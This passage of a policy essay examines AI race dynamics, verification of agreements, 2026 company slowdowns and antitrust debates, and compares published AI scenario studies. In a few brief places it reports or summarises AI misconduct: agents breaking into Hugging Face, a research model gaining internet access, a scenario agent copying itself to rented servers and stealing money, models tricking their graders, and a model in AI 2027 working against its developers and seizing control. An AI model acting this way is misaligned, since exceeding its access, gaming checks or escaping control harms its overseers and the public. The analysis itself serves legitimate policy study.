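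*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on whether speed itself is the danger. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the period before AGI, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. When states can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones, they assume the worst and respond in kind. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster move to AGI would shorten the period of uncertainty before it.

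Kreps also expects AGI to help governments avoid wars that start from misunderstanding, because they could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a round of sanctions. The argument holds only if rivals can observe each other's test results and the scale of each other's training runs. Kreps also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which makes the uncertain period much longer than most AI companies expect.

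In the same volume, Miles Brundage replies in effect that haste is already making companies careless. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies used to hold some models back for months.

Ambiguity can cause wars, as Kreps argues, but her solution needs both speed and openness, and a race tends to produce speed without openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race tends to produce secrecy. Removing ambiguity could backfire, because a government that is certain it is about to lose may be more dangerous than one that is unsure, as Amadori and colleagues' scenario illustrates. A plateau could reduce ambiguity with less risk, because rivals would have time to learn what existing systems can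 do, but they would still not know whether someone had secretly found a way past it.

James Fearon doubts that AGI would allow a disarming first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender would have decoys and other ways to deliver a bomb, and the attacker couldn't test the plan beforehand. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to start a preventive war. Karl Mueller warns that their beliefs may matter more than the truth. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

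### What inspectors can and can't check

An agreement lasts only if the parties can detect cheating in time to respond. In the repeated game, if cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds instead of one, the weight that rivals must put on the next round rises from 0.33 to 0.76 when W is 4, and from 0.75 to 0.93 when W is 9. Faster progress makes any delay worse, because the cheater gets further before anyone notices.

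Large training runs are relatively easy to monitor because they need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers, and use a great deal of electricity. Kreps suggests that governments track compute, audit hardware and look for characteristic patterns of energy use. Better algorithms leave no such traces. A researcher can memorise an important idea and take it elsewhere, and code, unlike a missile, is easy to copy and hide.

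Algorithmic progress also weakens limits on compute. Suppose an agreement bans any training run that would need 100,000 of today's chips. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given performance to a third of the previous year's level, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same capability will need about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four. Inspectors would find 1,200 chips much harder to locate than 100,000. This matters more if Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

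The parties could lower the limit each year, but they would eventually have to regulate a large number of ordinary computer users. They could also restrict research. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that combines compute thresholds, research restrictions, hardware consolidation and international verification. It recommends that governments start tracking chips and keep the supply chain concentrated now, so they can still restrain AI later if they decide to.

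How well a compute limit works during a stall depends on what caused the stall. If researchers have run out of ideas, the same limit holds AI to about the same capability from year to year. If money has run out but researchers are still making algorithms more efficient, a small, hidden project can do more each year with the same compute. A financial crash could therefore make an agreement harder to verify, even while making AI seem less urgent.

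An agreed pause also becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a follower that is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress by copying. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as it would with a fixed lag. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which makes a secret advance faster. After two years of the pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

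The leader must monitor the follower more closely when it has less time to react. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Joint commitments to keep doing safety research extend the period to 25.5 months, because they make the pause more valuable to both sides.

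Gan chose most of these values for illustration, so the order of the results is more informative than the dates. The example also assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which is faster than the 2.6-fold growth Li found worldwide. Slower growth would give the parties more time. The game also leaves out an important risk, that inspections can reveal military and commercial secrets. An agreement between equals is harder still, because a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

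Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND volume, think the problem of secrets makes traditional arms control unsuitable for AI, because military and civilian systems are often identical. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from large markets. The cartel would help governments interpret each other's deployments but would do little to slow a race for more capable models.

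### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

It seems easier to agree to share power while nobody knows who will have it. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100, and the race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If they are equally likely to win, each can expect 40 on average. A safe agreement to split the prize equally gives each 50, so both should sign.

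Suppose one country learns that it has a 90% chance of winning if there is no disaster. It can expect 72 from racing, so it refuses an equal split. It would still accept 80, and its rival, which can expect only 8 from racing, would accept 20. A late agreement is therefore possible, but it gives most of the power to the leader. In this example, the leader refuses an equal split once its chance of winning passes 62.5%.

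Armstrong and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, although the teams in their model don't negotiate. Teams took the fewest risks when they knew nobody's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's leading companies know much more about how their capabilities compare.

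The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of a late and unequal bargain. States that already had nuclear weapons kept them and shared civilian nuclear technology, while the others promised not to build nuclear weapons. An agreement in 1944 might have left most of the world with more power, but few governments knew then that such weapons were being developed.

AI raises the same difficulty. Governments pay attention once the technology is obviously powerful, but by then they also have a better idea of who is ahead. Fast progress leaves little time between governments paying attention and the leader becoming clearer. A stall could help by letting followers catch up and making the next leader uncertain, though only partly, because the United States and a few companies would still own most of the chips and could expect to benefit most from a new method.

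Partners who are equally strong when they promise to share power in ten years' time may also not be equal by then, and the stronger one will be tempted to break the agreement. Inspectors and joint control over important equipment would have to be in place before that happens. Because these take a long time to set up, the work is urgent even if AI progress is slow.

### What middle powers can do

Middle powers, which have real economic or military weight but can't compete at the frontier alone, have few good options if progress continues. Amadori and colleagues think such a country has little chance of winning a race and can't by itself force a superpower to stop. It could ally with one of the racers, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the ally would have to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a terrible war. Even then, the middle power would have no protection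 if its victorious ally turned against it. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that rapid progress will frustrate countries that hope to stay independent.

Middle powers have more influence when they act together. Several of them are home to companies that the chip industry can't easily replace, including the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. These states could make continued supply conditional on an agreement between the superpowers, or on a share in its benefits. The threat works best while AI progress depends on new chips, and it would provoke strong pressure from whichever superpower it hurt most.

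A plateau gives middle powers more choice. They can run open-weight models on their own computers, and they have time to build data centres and train specialists. In Sullivan and Feldman's plateau scenarios, the United States and China compete to supply everyone else, so customers can bargain with both over price, data protection and local control. This bargaining position could be temporary. Amadori and colleagues warn that if companies based in a superpower automate much of a middle power's economy, the middle power loses diplomatic leverage because the superpower could threaten to cut it off. Democracies would also be more exposed to mass manipulation.

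Britain is trying to broker a global agreement on AI. In September, Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that the prime minister would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek one. On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to accept that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). One reason he gives, in CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), is that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months".

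Burnham wants the deal, known as the Manchester Compact, to ensure that people can step in to control AI, that someone reports incidents and that independent bodies check whether systems are safe, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of these would limit how fast anyone develops AI, so the compact would leave the temptation to race mostly unchanged. Incident reports could still bring governments closer to a shared view of the danger, which Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation. Independent checks would also help if the checkers had access to unreleased models.

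Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids restricting British companies alone, but it delays domestic rules until there is a deal, which the United States and China may never sign. If progress continues at its recent pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete will grow about tenfold during Britain's year-long presidency.

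## Deliberate slowdowns and who gains from them

AI companies can also slow down without an international agreement, and some did so in 2026. In a deliberate slowdown, unlike a stall, somebody decides which work stops, who has to stop it and when they may start again. Followers can usually catch up during a technical stall, but during a slowdown they can do so only if its rules let them continue. A slowdown also leaves the methods for further progress intact, so the people who ordered it can end it when it suits them. A company that plans to resume training in January can have its data, chips and staff ready on the first day.

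### How the rules change the gap

A slowdown can restrict the training of new models, their public release, or their use inside the company that built them. It can cover one firm, the leading firms or everyone. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year and a follower is six months behind the leader. The leader then starts with 3.2 times the follower's effective compute. The table shows the gap after six months under different rules. At half speed, a developer needs a year to make six months' normal progress.

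| Rule | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Full | Full | 3.2-fold |
| Leading firms stop | Zero | Full | None |
| Leading firms go at half speed | Half | Full | 1.8-fold |
| Everyone stops | Zero | Zero | 3.2-fold |
| Everyone goes at half speed | Half | Half | 3.2-fold |
| Nobody may exceed the leader's present level | Zero | Full | None |
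| Leader withholds new models but uses them itself | Three quarters | Half | 4.2-fold |

The speeds in the last row are an assumption about what happens when followers have less to copy.

If only the leaders slow down, they can delay the frontier by at most the length of their lead. If they are six months ahead and slow to half speed, the followers catch up after a year. By then the frontier is six months behind where it would have been, and the followers determine how fast it advances from then on. Anything that slows the followers too, such as export controls on chips, would allow a longer delay.

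A halt for everyone keeps AI developers in their current order. A follower that would have caught up during a stall has to stay where it is, while the leader keeps selling the best product. The leader may become more profitable, since it no longer has to pay to develop a better one.

Under a fixed cap, followers can catch up with the leader but can't overtake it. A cap on compute alone would become less restrictive as algorithms improved.

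Limits can also move with the frontier. A rule might forbid anyone to use a model more than three months ahead of the best rival's, which would cap the gap at 1.8-fold and let the leader use better models only as its nearest rival improved. Another might impose duties only on models near the frontier, so followers would be exempt until they got close. Limits could also apply to research compute. If a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, halving both budgets leaves the ratio at ten, but capping both at the follower's level removes the leader's compute advantage.

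### The calls and pauses of 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Earlier that month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported.

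On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the direction he proposed, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling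 us plainly*.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes the company made, including training frontier models without live internet access. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an 11-day halt lets a rival gain at most about 7%. During the pause, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

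In late November, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier companies with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government powers to control the pace of frontier development. It still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

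Amodei also announced three measures that Anthropic had taken on its own. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what its developers intend). It had held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities.

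On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such a rule would favor a company with a large safety team that could prove its safeguards first, unless everyone had to wait until several companies were ready.

### How much delay the measures would cause

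The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated with its model that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all of Anthropic's work had stopped for that long, it would have lost nearly half of a three-month lead. But research continued, and the company could keep improving the models it already had. If the pause set Anthropic back only three days, a rival would gain about 2% in effective compute, compared with about 30% from a full six-week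 delay. The low estimate also fits Kaplan's view that better algorithms have recently mattered more than bigger training runs.

The waiting period would slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Such a wait matters more as progress speeds up. If a company needs six months to build each generation, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most half. If AI had cut the cycle to one month, the same wait could make it four times as long. These are upper limits because researchers can keep using the older model during the wait.

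| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians from Lifland's model are highly uncertain. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Even so, the rule delays the second milestone by only about twice the length of the wait.

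A waiting period is one of the few designs that directly restrict a leader's most valuable asset, since the company with the best model loses the most research help. The effect depends on who has to wait. If only one company waits but sells its new model immediately, its rivals can use the model in their research two weeks before that company does.

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes for a year or two, and he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, the United States couldn't gain a year or two without either losing its lead or slowing China as well. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants tighter chip controls to slow China. Lifland thinks the slowdown must last many years, which probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI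 research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate that agreement. If China raced regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

### Whether slowing down entrenches the leaders

If the largest AI companies slow down while everyone else continues, the others catch up. Critics nonetheless worry that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to compete, as Allyn (2026) reported for NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. The critics would be right if the rules also held back smaller firms, or if the leaders stopped releasing models that others learn from.

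In September, David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

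The word "cartel" fits some designs better than others. A cartel normally restricts what customers can buy in order to keep prices up. If companies agreed only to limit training, they could still compete on price with all their existing models, though customers would wait longer for better ones. An agreement to withhold finished models would be much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Sacks's alternative, that each company hold back on its own, avoids the legal problem but puts any company that does so at a disadvantage.

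In October, Sacks argued that a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model. He is right that this threshold would cover more companies over time. If compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, a start-up that now trains with a tenth of that amount will cross the threshold in under six years on an unchanged budget, or in under two if its budget also grows 2.5-fold a year.

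A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A limit ten times higher would exempt some of the best models in the world. Lawmakers could tie the threshold to the largest current training run, so that it rose automatically and left small firms alone, but a model that can help someone make a weapon would still be dangerous after better models appeared. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

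Sacks responded to Amodei's November plan with a charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that companies get rules written in their own favour. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, while makers of small custom models can't. Suppose assessments and audits cost $50 million a year. Anthropic recently spent close to $10 billion on computing in a single quarter. At that rate, $50 million would be about an eighth of one percent of its annual computing bill. For a start-up that spends $100 million a year on everything, it would be half the budget. An exemption for small models would spare that start-up at first, but it would have to start paying just as it became a serious competitor.

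In a partial reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says he wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes any weakening of liability. A company that followed the rules would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. This addresses Sacks's complaint about approval replacing liability, because large companies couldn't use approval to protect themselves from lawsuits. It doesn't address the complaint about fixed costs, and letting every state add its own rules could raise those costs for small firms.

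Amodei's case for pacing also gives the critics some support. In September he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that preserves the leaders' advantage doesn't help their rivals catch up. In November he acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company aims to lead the market so that competitors copy its safety practices, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that this amounts to racing to superintelligence, and that a company can set an example from second place. A company that thinks it has to lead to do good will naturally prefer rules that protect its lead.

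Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's voluntary measures were costly. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's newsletter. Investors evidently didn't expect the plan to hurt the company much, but this is weak evidence because it covers only one morning's trading, a week after the price had fallen below its IPO level.

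Rules can still be justified even if leading companies might benefit from them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the regulation. This distinction is useful because a rule's effect on competition depends so much on details, such as the threshold and whether followers have to stop too, which the companies know more about than most legislators do.

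### When companies withhold models but use them

Withholding a model from the public can widen the gap between its owner and everyone else, even if progress slows. When the leading developer stops releasing models, its competitors can't distill the new ones or use them in their own research, while its own researchers still can.

In the table's last row, the leader slows to three quarters of its normal speed and the followers to half. After six months the gap has grown from 3.2-fold to 4.2-fold. The gap between public models, however, would have shrunk to 1.8-fold, because the leader's would stay the same while the followers' improved. Governments and customers could therefore mistake this kind of slowdown for a stall in which power was spreading, and they would have little reason to suspect otherwise.

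The followers might slow down less than this. If they continued at full speed while the leader stayed at three-quarters speed, the real gap would shrink to 2.4-fold. The result depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from released models.

An unreleased model can also give its owner knowledge that nobody else has. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. A company or government that wanted to exploit such a discovery could have kept it secret instead.

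Withholding a model is still sometimes the safer choice. If a model can break into computer systems and its safeguards are weak, releasing it gives that ability to criminals as well as to rival developers. Anthropic's waiting period limits internal use too, but after 14 days the company can use the model in its own research, while the public may not get it for months. Evaluators inside the company can find out what it is doing with the model, but their access doesn't give anyone else the model's abilities.

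Governments may withhold models as well. Leicht argues in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that states might restrict the spread of model parameters to protect the frontier, and that great powers would guard their military AI closely. He warns that lack of access could threaten other countries' economies and security, and that those countries might turn to sabotage or even war. Withholding models could reduce the risk of misuse but make conflict between states more likely.

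### One project instead of several

The most extreme way to control the pace of AI would be to merge the leading Western efforts into a single government-backed project. Forethought's *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) found serious arguments for and against this.

A single project could slow down more easily. Competing American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so each risks falling behind if it stops to fix a safety problem. A merged project would have no domestic rival and could use its whole lead over China to proceed more cautiously. It would also have more chips. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had about 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone.

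But Forethought doubts this would end the race. China might respond to a government project by speeding up its own. The US government could also use the extra chips to go faster instead of taking more care, especially if it had justified the project as a way to beat China.

Merging AI companies into a single project would also have an uncertain effect on security. A government could concentrate its protection on one organisation, and spies would have fewer places to steal from. But a single project that held the best AI in the West would attract stronger attacks, perhaps earlier than separate companies would. A government could also help several companies improve their security without merging them.

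Forethought weighs these possible benefits against the loss of independent checks on whoever controls the project. When several companies compete, customers and employees can leave one for another, and outsiders can use one company's AI to examine what another is doing. If AI grows tenfold a year, an American rival three months behind the leader trails by a factor of about 1.8. If a merger left Chinese developers as the nearest competitors, 6 to 12 months behind, the gap would be between 3.2-fold and tenfold, and nobody in the United States outside the project would have comparable AI.

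A government can regulate companies because it is separate from them. If it ran the only AI project, the same officials might decide how fast AI advanced, who could use it and whether anyone outside could inspect it. They could announce a slowdown and continue in secret, with no competitor in a position to notice. Legislators and courts could still set limits, but they would depend on the project for most of what they knew about it.

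Forethought tentatively concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good because of the danger of concentrated power, though it was very unsure. Much would depend on the project's design. A project in which several branches of government had to approve major decisions, and allied countries had their own access to the models, would be much harder for one leader to misuse than a secret programme under a president's sole command. Such a project would also take longer to set up, and a government in a hurry to get ahead of China might not wait for it.

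## How published scenario studies link progress to the control of power

Governments and research groups have written scenarios in which many of these mechanisms operate at once. Writing a scenario requires deciding who builds AI, who can use it and how states respond, so scenarios can show combinations that are easy to miss when looking at one mechanism at a time. They aren't evidence that the events they describe will happen.

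### Five British scenarios

The UK government's science office built its scenarios for 2030 from six important, hard-to-predict factors: capability, distribution (who develops frontier models and who can access them), security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Officials described two plausible extremes for each factor and gave every scenario a score from 1 to 5. The first edition, written in 2023, used five factors, whose extremes give 32 combinations. Officials discarded the incoherent or implausible ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. The June 2026 edition updates that set and leaves out any response by the British government, because officials want to use the scenarios to test such responses.

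| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Distribution | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A higher distribution score means more developers at the frontier and easier access to their models. The scores partly fit the hypothesis that slow progress spreads power, since the two slow scenarios average 4 on distribution and the other three average 2. But Slow Burn and Augmented Growth have the same score, and the scenarios with the highest and lowest cooperation scores have the same level of capability.

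The two slow scenarios differ mainly in whom the slowdown hurts. In Slow Burn, limits on chips, data and current methods slow progress. A market crash in 2028 ruins many start-ups, while the big technology companies survive and the United States keeps a narrow lead. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which need less compute, so the frontier companies lose much of their value. American, European and Chinese suppliers then compete for customers.

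Some power in Open Frontier is concentrated, even though its distribution score is 5. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, and China uses other countries' dependence on them as leverage. Many middle powers rely less on one superpower and more on the other. Officials also think slower progress makes a rival more likely to overtake the United States. In Slow Burn, competition turns to price, which favours China because of its energy supply and factories.

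The two scenarios of continued progress have nearly the same AI but very different politics. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead. Laws, customs and a shortage of compute keep people involved in most tasks, so workers keep much of their bargaining power. In Transformation Economy, only two American companies can afford the largest training runs, open-weight models are about 18 months behind, and half of the people who lose their jobs to AI don't find new ones. A country's access to the best systems depends partly on its political alignment.

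Cooperation in Augmented Growth is weaker than its score of 5 suggests. Accidents lead allies to agree on safety standards, but other states comply only partly, inspectors struggle to verify compliance, and nobody agrees to slow AI down.

It is also odd that Take-Off scores higher on distribution than Transformation Economy, since in Take-Off a partnership between the US government and its leading companies controls the best AI. One likely reason is that the public can use systems only about six months behind the best. But if effective compute grows 1,000-fold a year, a six-month lag is a 32-fold gap, the same as an 18-month lag when compute grows tenfold a year.

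Two revisions have moved the set towards the common hypothesis. Slow Burn replaced the scenario AI Disappoints, which had the lowest possible score for access. Officials raised the score because they expected that developers would concentrate on products and that open-weight models would stay reasonably accessible. (An annex gives the new score as 2, but the scenario itself gives it as 3.) Open Frontier replaced AI Wild West, and officials lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 to make it a slowdown. Both changes are reasonable, but a pattern that depends so much on two editorial decisions is weak evidence about the world.

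### A plateau with two endings, and concentration without an explosion

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, completed the five scenarios in *The future of AI* in April 2025. Each has two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI automates AI research and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. The companies are invented. FrontierAI leads the field, and OmniAI publishes the weights of its models.

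In the Plateau scenario, good training data runs out, models learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. In 2027 FrontierAI makes a last attempt with five times as much compute as any public model has used.

In the first ending, "A bright winter", the attempt brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, start-ups close or become consultancies, and only the biggest companies are secure. But free models keep prices low, and by 2029 AI is cheap and available to nearly everyone.

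In the second, "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds, and OmniAI has a comparable model four months later. It publishes the weights with safeguards against harmful retraining but withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Volunteers soon write their own version of the software, and in December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards. Criminals use the model to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Closed providers then sell cyber-defence to small businesses that depend on it.

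In the second ending, the trouble starts when a breakthrough ends the plateau in a world where ideas and models circulate freely. Followers catch up within months, as they would if copying were easy, but the closed companies still regain the market because openness has made their customers need protection.

In CFG's Big AI scenario, power becomes concentrated without an intelligence explosion. AI speeds up research by about 50%, and agents still need supervision. Five American companies pull ahead because they control chips, cloud services, user data and the products people already use. Under pressure from investors, OmniAI stops publishing its best models. Deepfakes of the US president then give the government a reason to restrict open models, and the companies' executives encourage the restrictions.

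How much power the five companies gain depends on whether customers have another supplier. In "The agent economy", a European company trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. One American company carries out its threat to leave the EU, but the other four stay, and customers can also switch to slightly weaker open models. In "Silicon blackmail", an American order stops cloud providers from hosting large training runs for open models, even abroad. The five companies reportedly divide the market between them. When the three that still operate in Europe threaten to leave, the European Commission refuses to give in, and within weeks the three begin to suspend their services. By then the companies focus more on making money from their products than on improving their models, so their power doesn't depend on rapid progress.

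CFG's other three scenarios involve faster progress:

- In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, after which governments either agree on a treaty that licenses a few companies or let a limited pause erode.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China turn their AI companies' work into secret state projects, which leads to a war over Taiwan or a truce among three suspicious blocs.
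- In Take-off, AI automates its own research and comes to run most of the world, comfortably for people in one ending and after a series of assassinations in the other.

### Futures in which human-level AI arrives

None of the eight futures in the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* includes a plateau in AI progress. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AI able to do any intellectual task is possible and would transform the world, unless something halts its development first. They chose the futures for the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood, and tested and revised them through 26 interviews.

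| Outcome | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of the outcome. Their table can't support that claim, because they designed it so that each outcome occurs once with several developers and once with a single leader. They acknowledge that the two axes also influence each other.

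In the future with a coalition of democracies, AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, so the United States can let companies and allies use it widely. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of it and decides who gets access. A government might therefore centralise AI because of what it does best, even if no developer had a large natural lead.

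In The Wild Frontier, AI is cheap to build and chip controls fail, so companies, criminals and political radicals get systems as good as those of states, and governments exhaust themselves responding. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains influence by using AI across its society and selling surveillance technology abroad, while unemployment and unrest preoccupy the United States. China could still gain influence this way if AI progress stalled, because the strategy relies more on adoption than on new capabilities.

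*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a slowdown shortly before superintelligence. In late 2027, researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that their best model is working against them. In one ending, the company continues anyway, and the AI eventually takes control and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, returns to models whose reasoning people can follow, and brings in outside experts, while the government gives it other American companies' compute. The company then builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. The committee uses its power fairly well, but nobody else could stop it from abusing that power.

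The idea that similar technology could lead to opposite political outcomes predates these studies. In "Five Worlds of AI" (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described an optimistic world, Futurama, and a grim one, AI-Dystopia, that have much the same AI. In AI-Dystopia, powerful people and institutions use it to entrench themselves. Progress stalls in only one of the five worlds, AI-Fizzle.

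### The scenarios side by side

The table orders a selection of the scenarios roughly from slow progress to fast.

| Scenario | Study | Trajectory | Who ends up with power | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bright winter | CFG | Stalls | The largest companies, with free models as an alternative | Some biosecurity protocols |
| Slow Burn | UK government | Slows | Big technology companies, the US narrowly ahead | Limited |
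| Open Frontier | UK government | Slows | Many suppliers, with much of the world dependent on China | Little between two blocs |
| Decentralised mayhem | CFG | Stalls, then jumps | Closed providers of cyber-defence | Matching bans on large open models |
| The agent economy | CFG | Moderate | Five US companies, with European and open rivals | Little |
| Silicon blackmail | CFG | Moderate | Five US companies | None between the US and Europe |
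| Augmented Growth | UK government | Continues | Several US companies, under government influence | Allied safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | UK government | Continues | Two US companies | Almost none |
| The Corked Bottle | Pavel and colleagues | Slowed by treaty | The United States and China | A treaty that both evade |
| Licensed utopia (Diplomacy) | CFG | Fast, under licence | A few licensed companies | A treaty among dozens of countries |
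| Multipolar world (Arms Race) | CFG | Fast, then restricted | The United States, China and the EU | A truce with inspections |
| The New '90s | Pavel and colleagues | Human-level AI arrives | The US government | On American terms |
| The Wild Frontier | Pavel and colleagues | Human-level AI arrives | Many states, companies and other groups | None that works |
| Slowdown ending | *AI 2027* | Slows briefly, then accelerates | A small American committee | A late deal with China |
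| Take-Off | UK government | Accelerates | A US public-private partnership, and increasingly its AI | None |
| Race ending | *AI 2027* | Accelerates | AI | A deal that serves the AIs |

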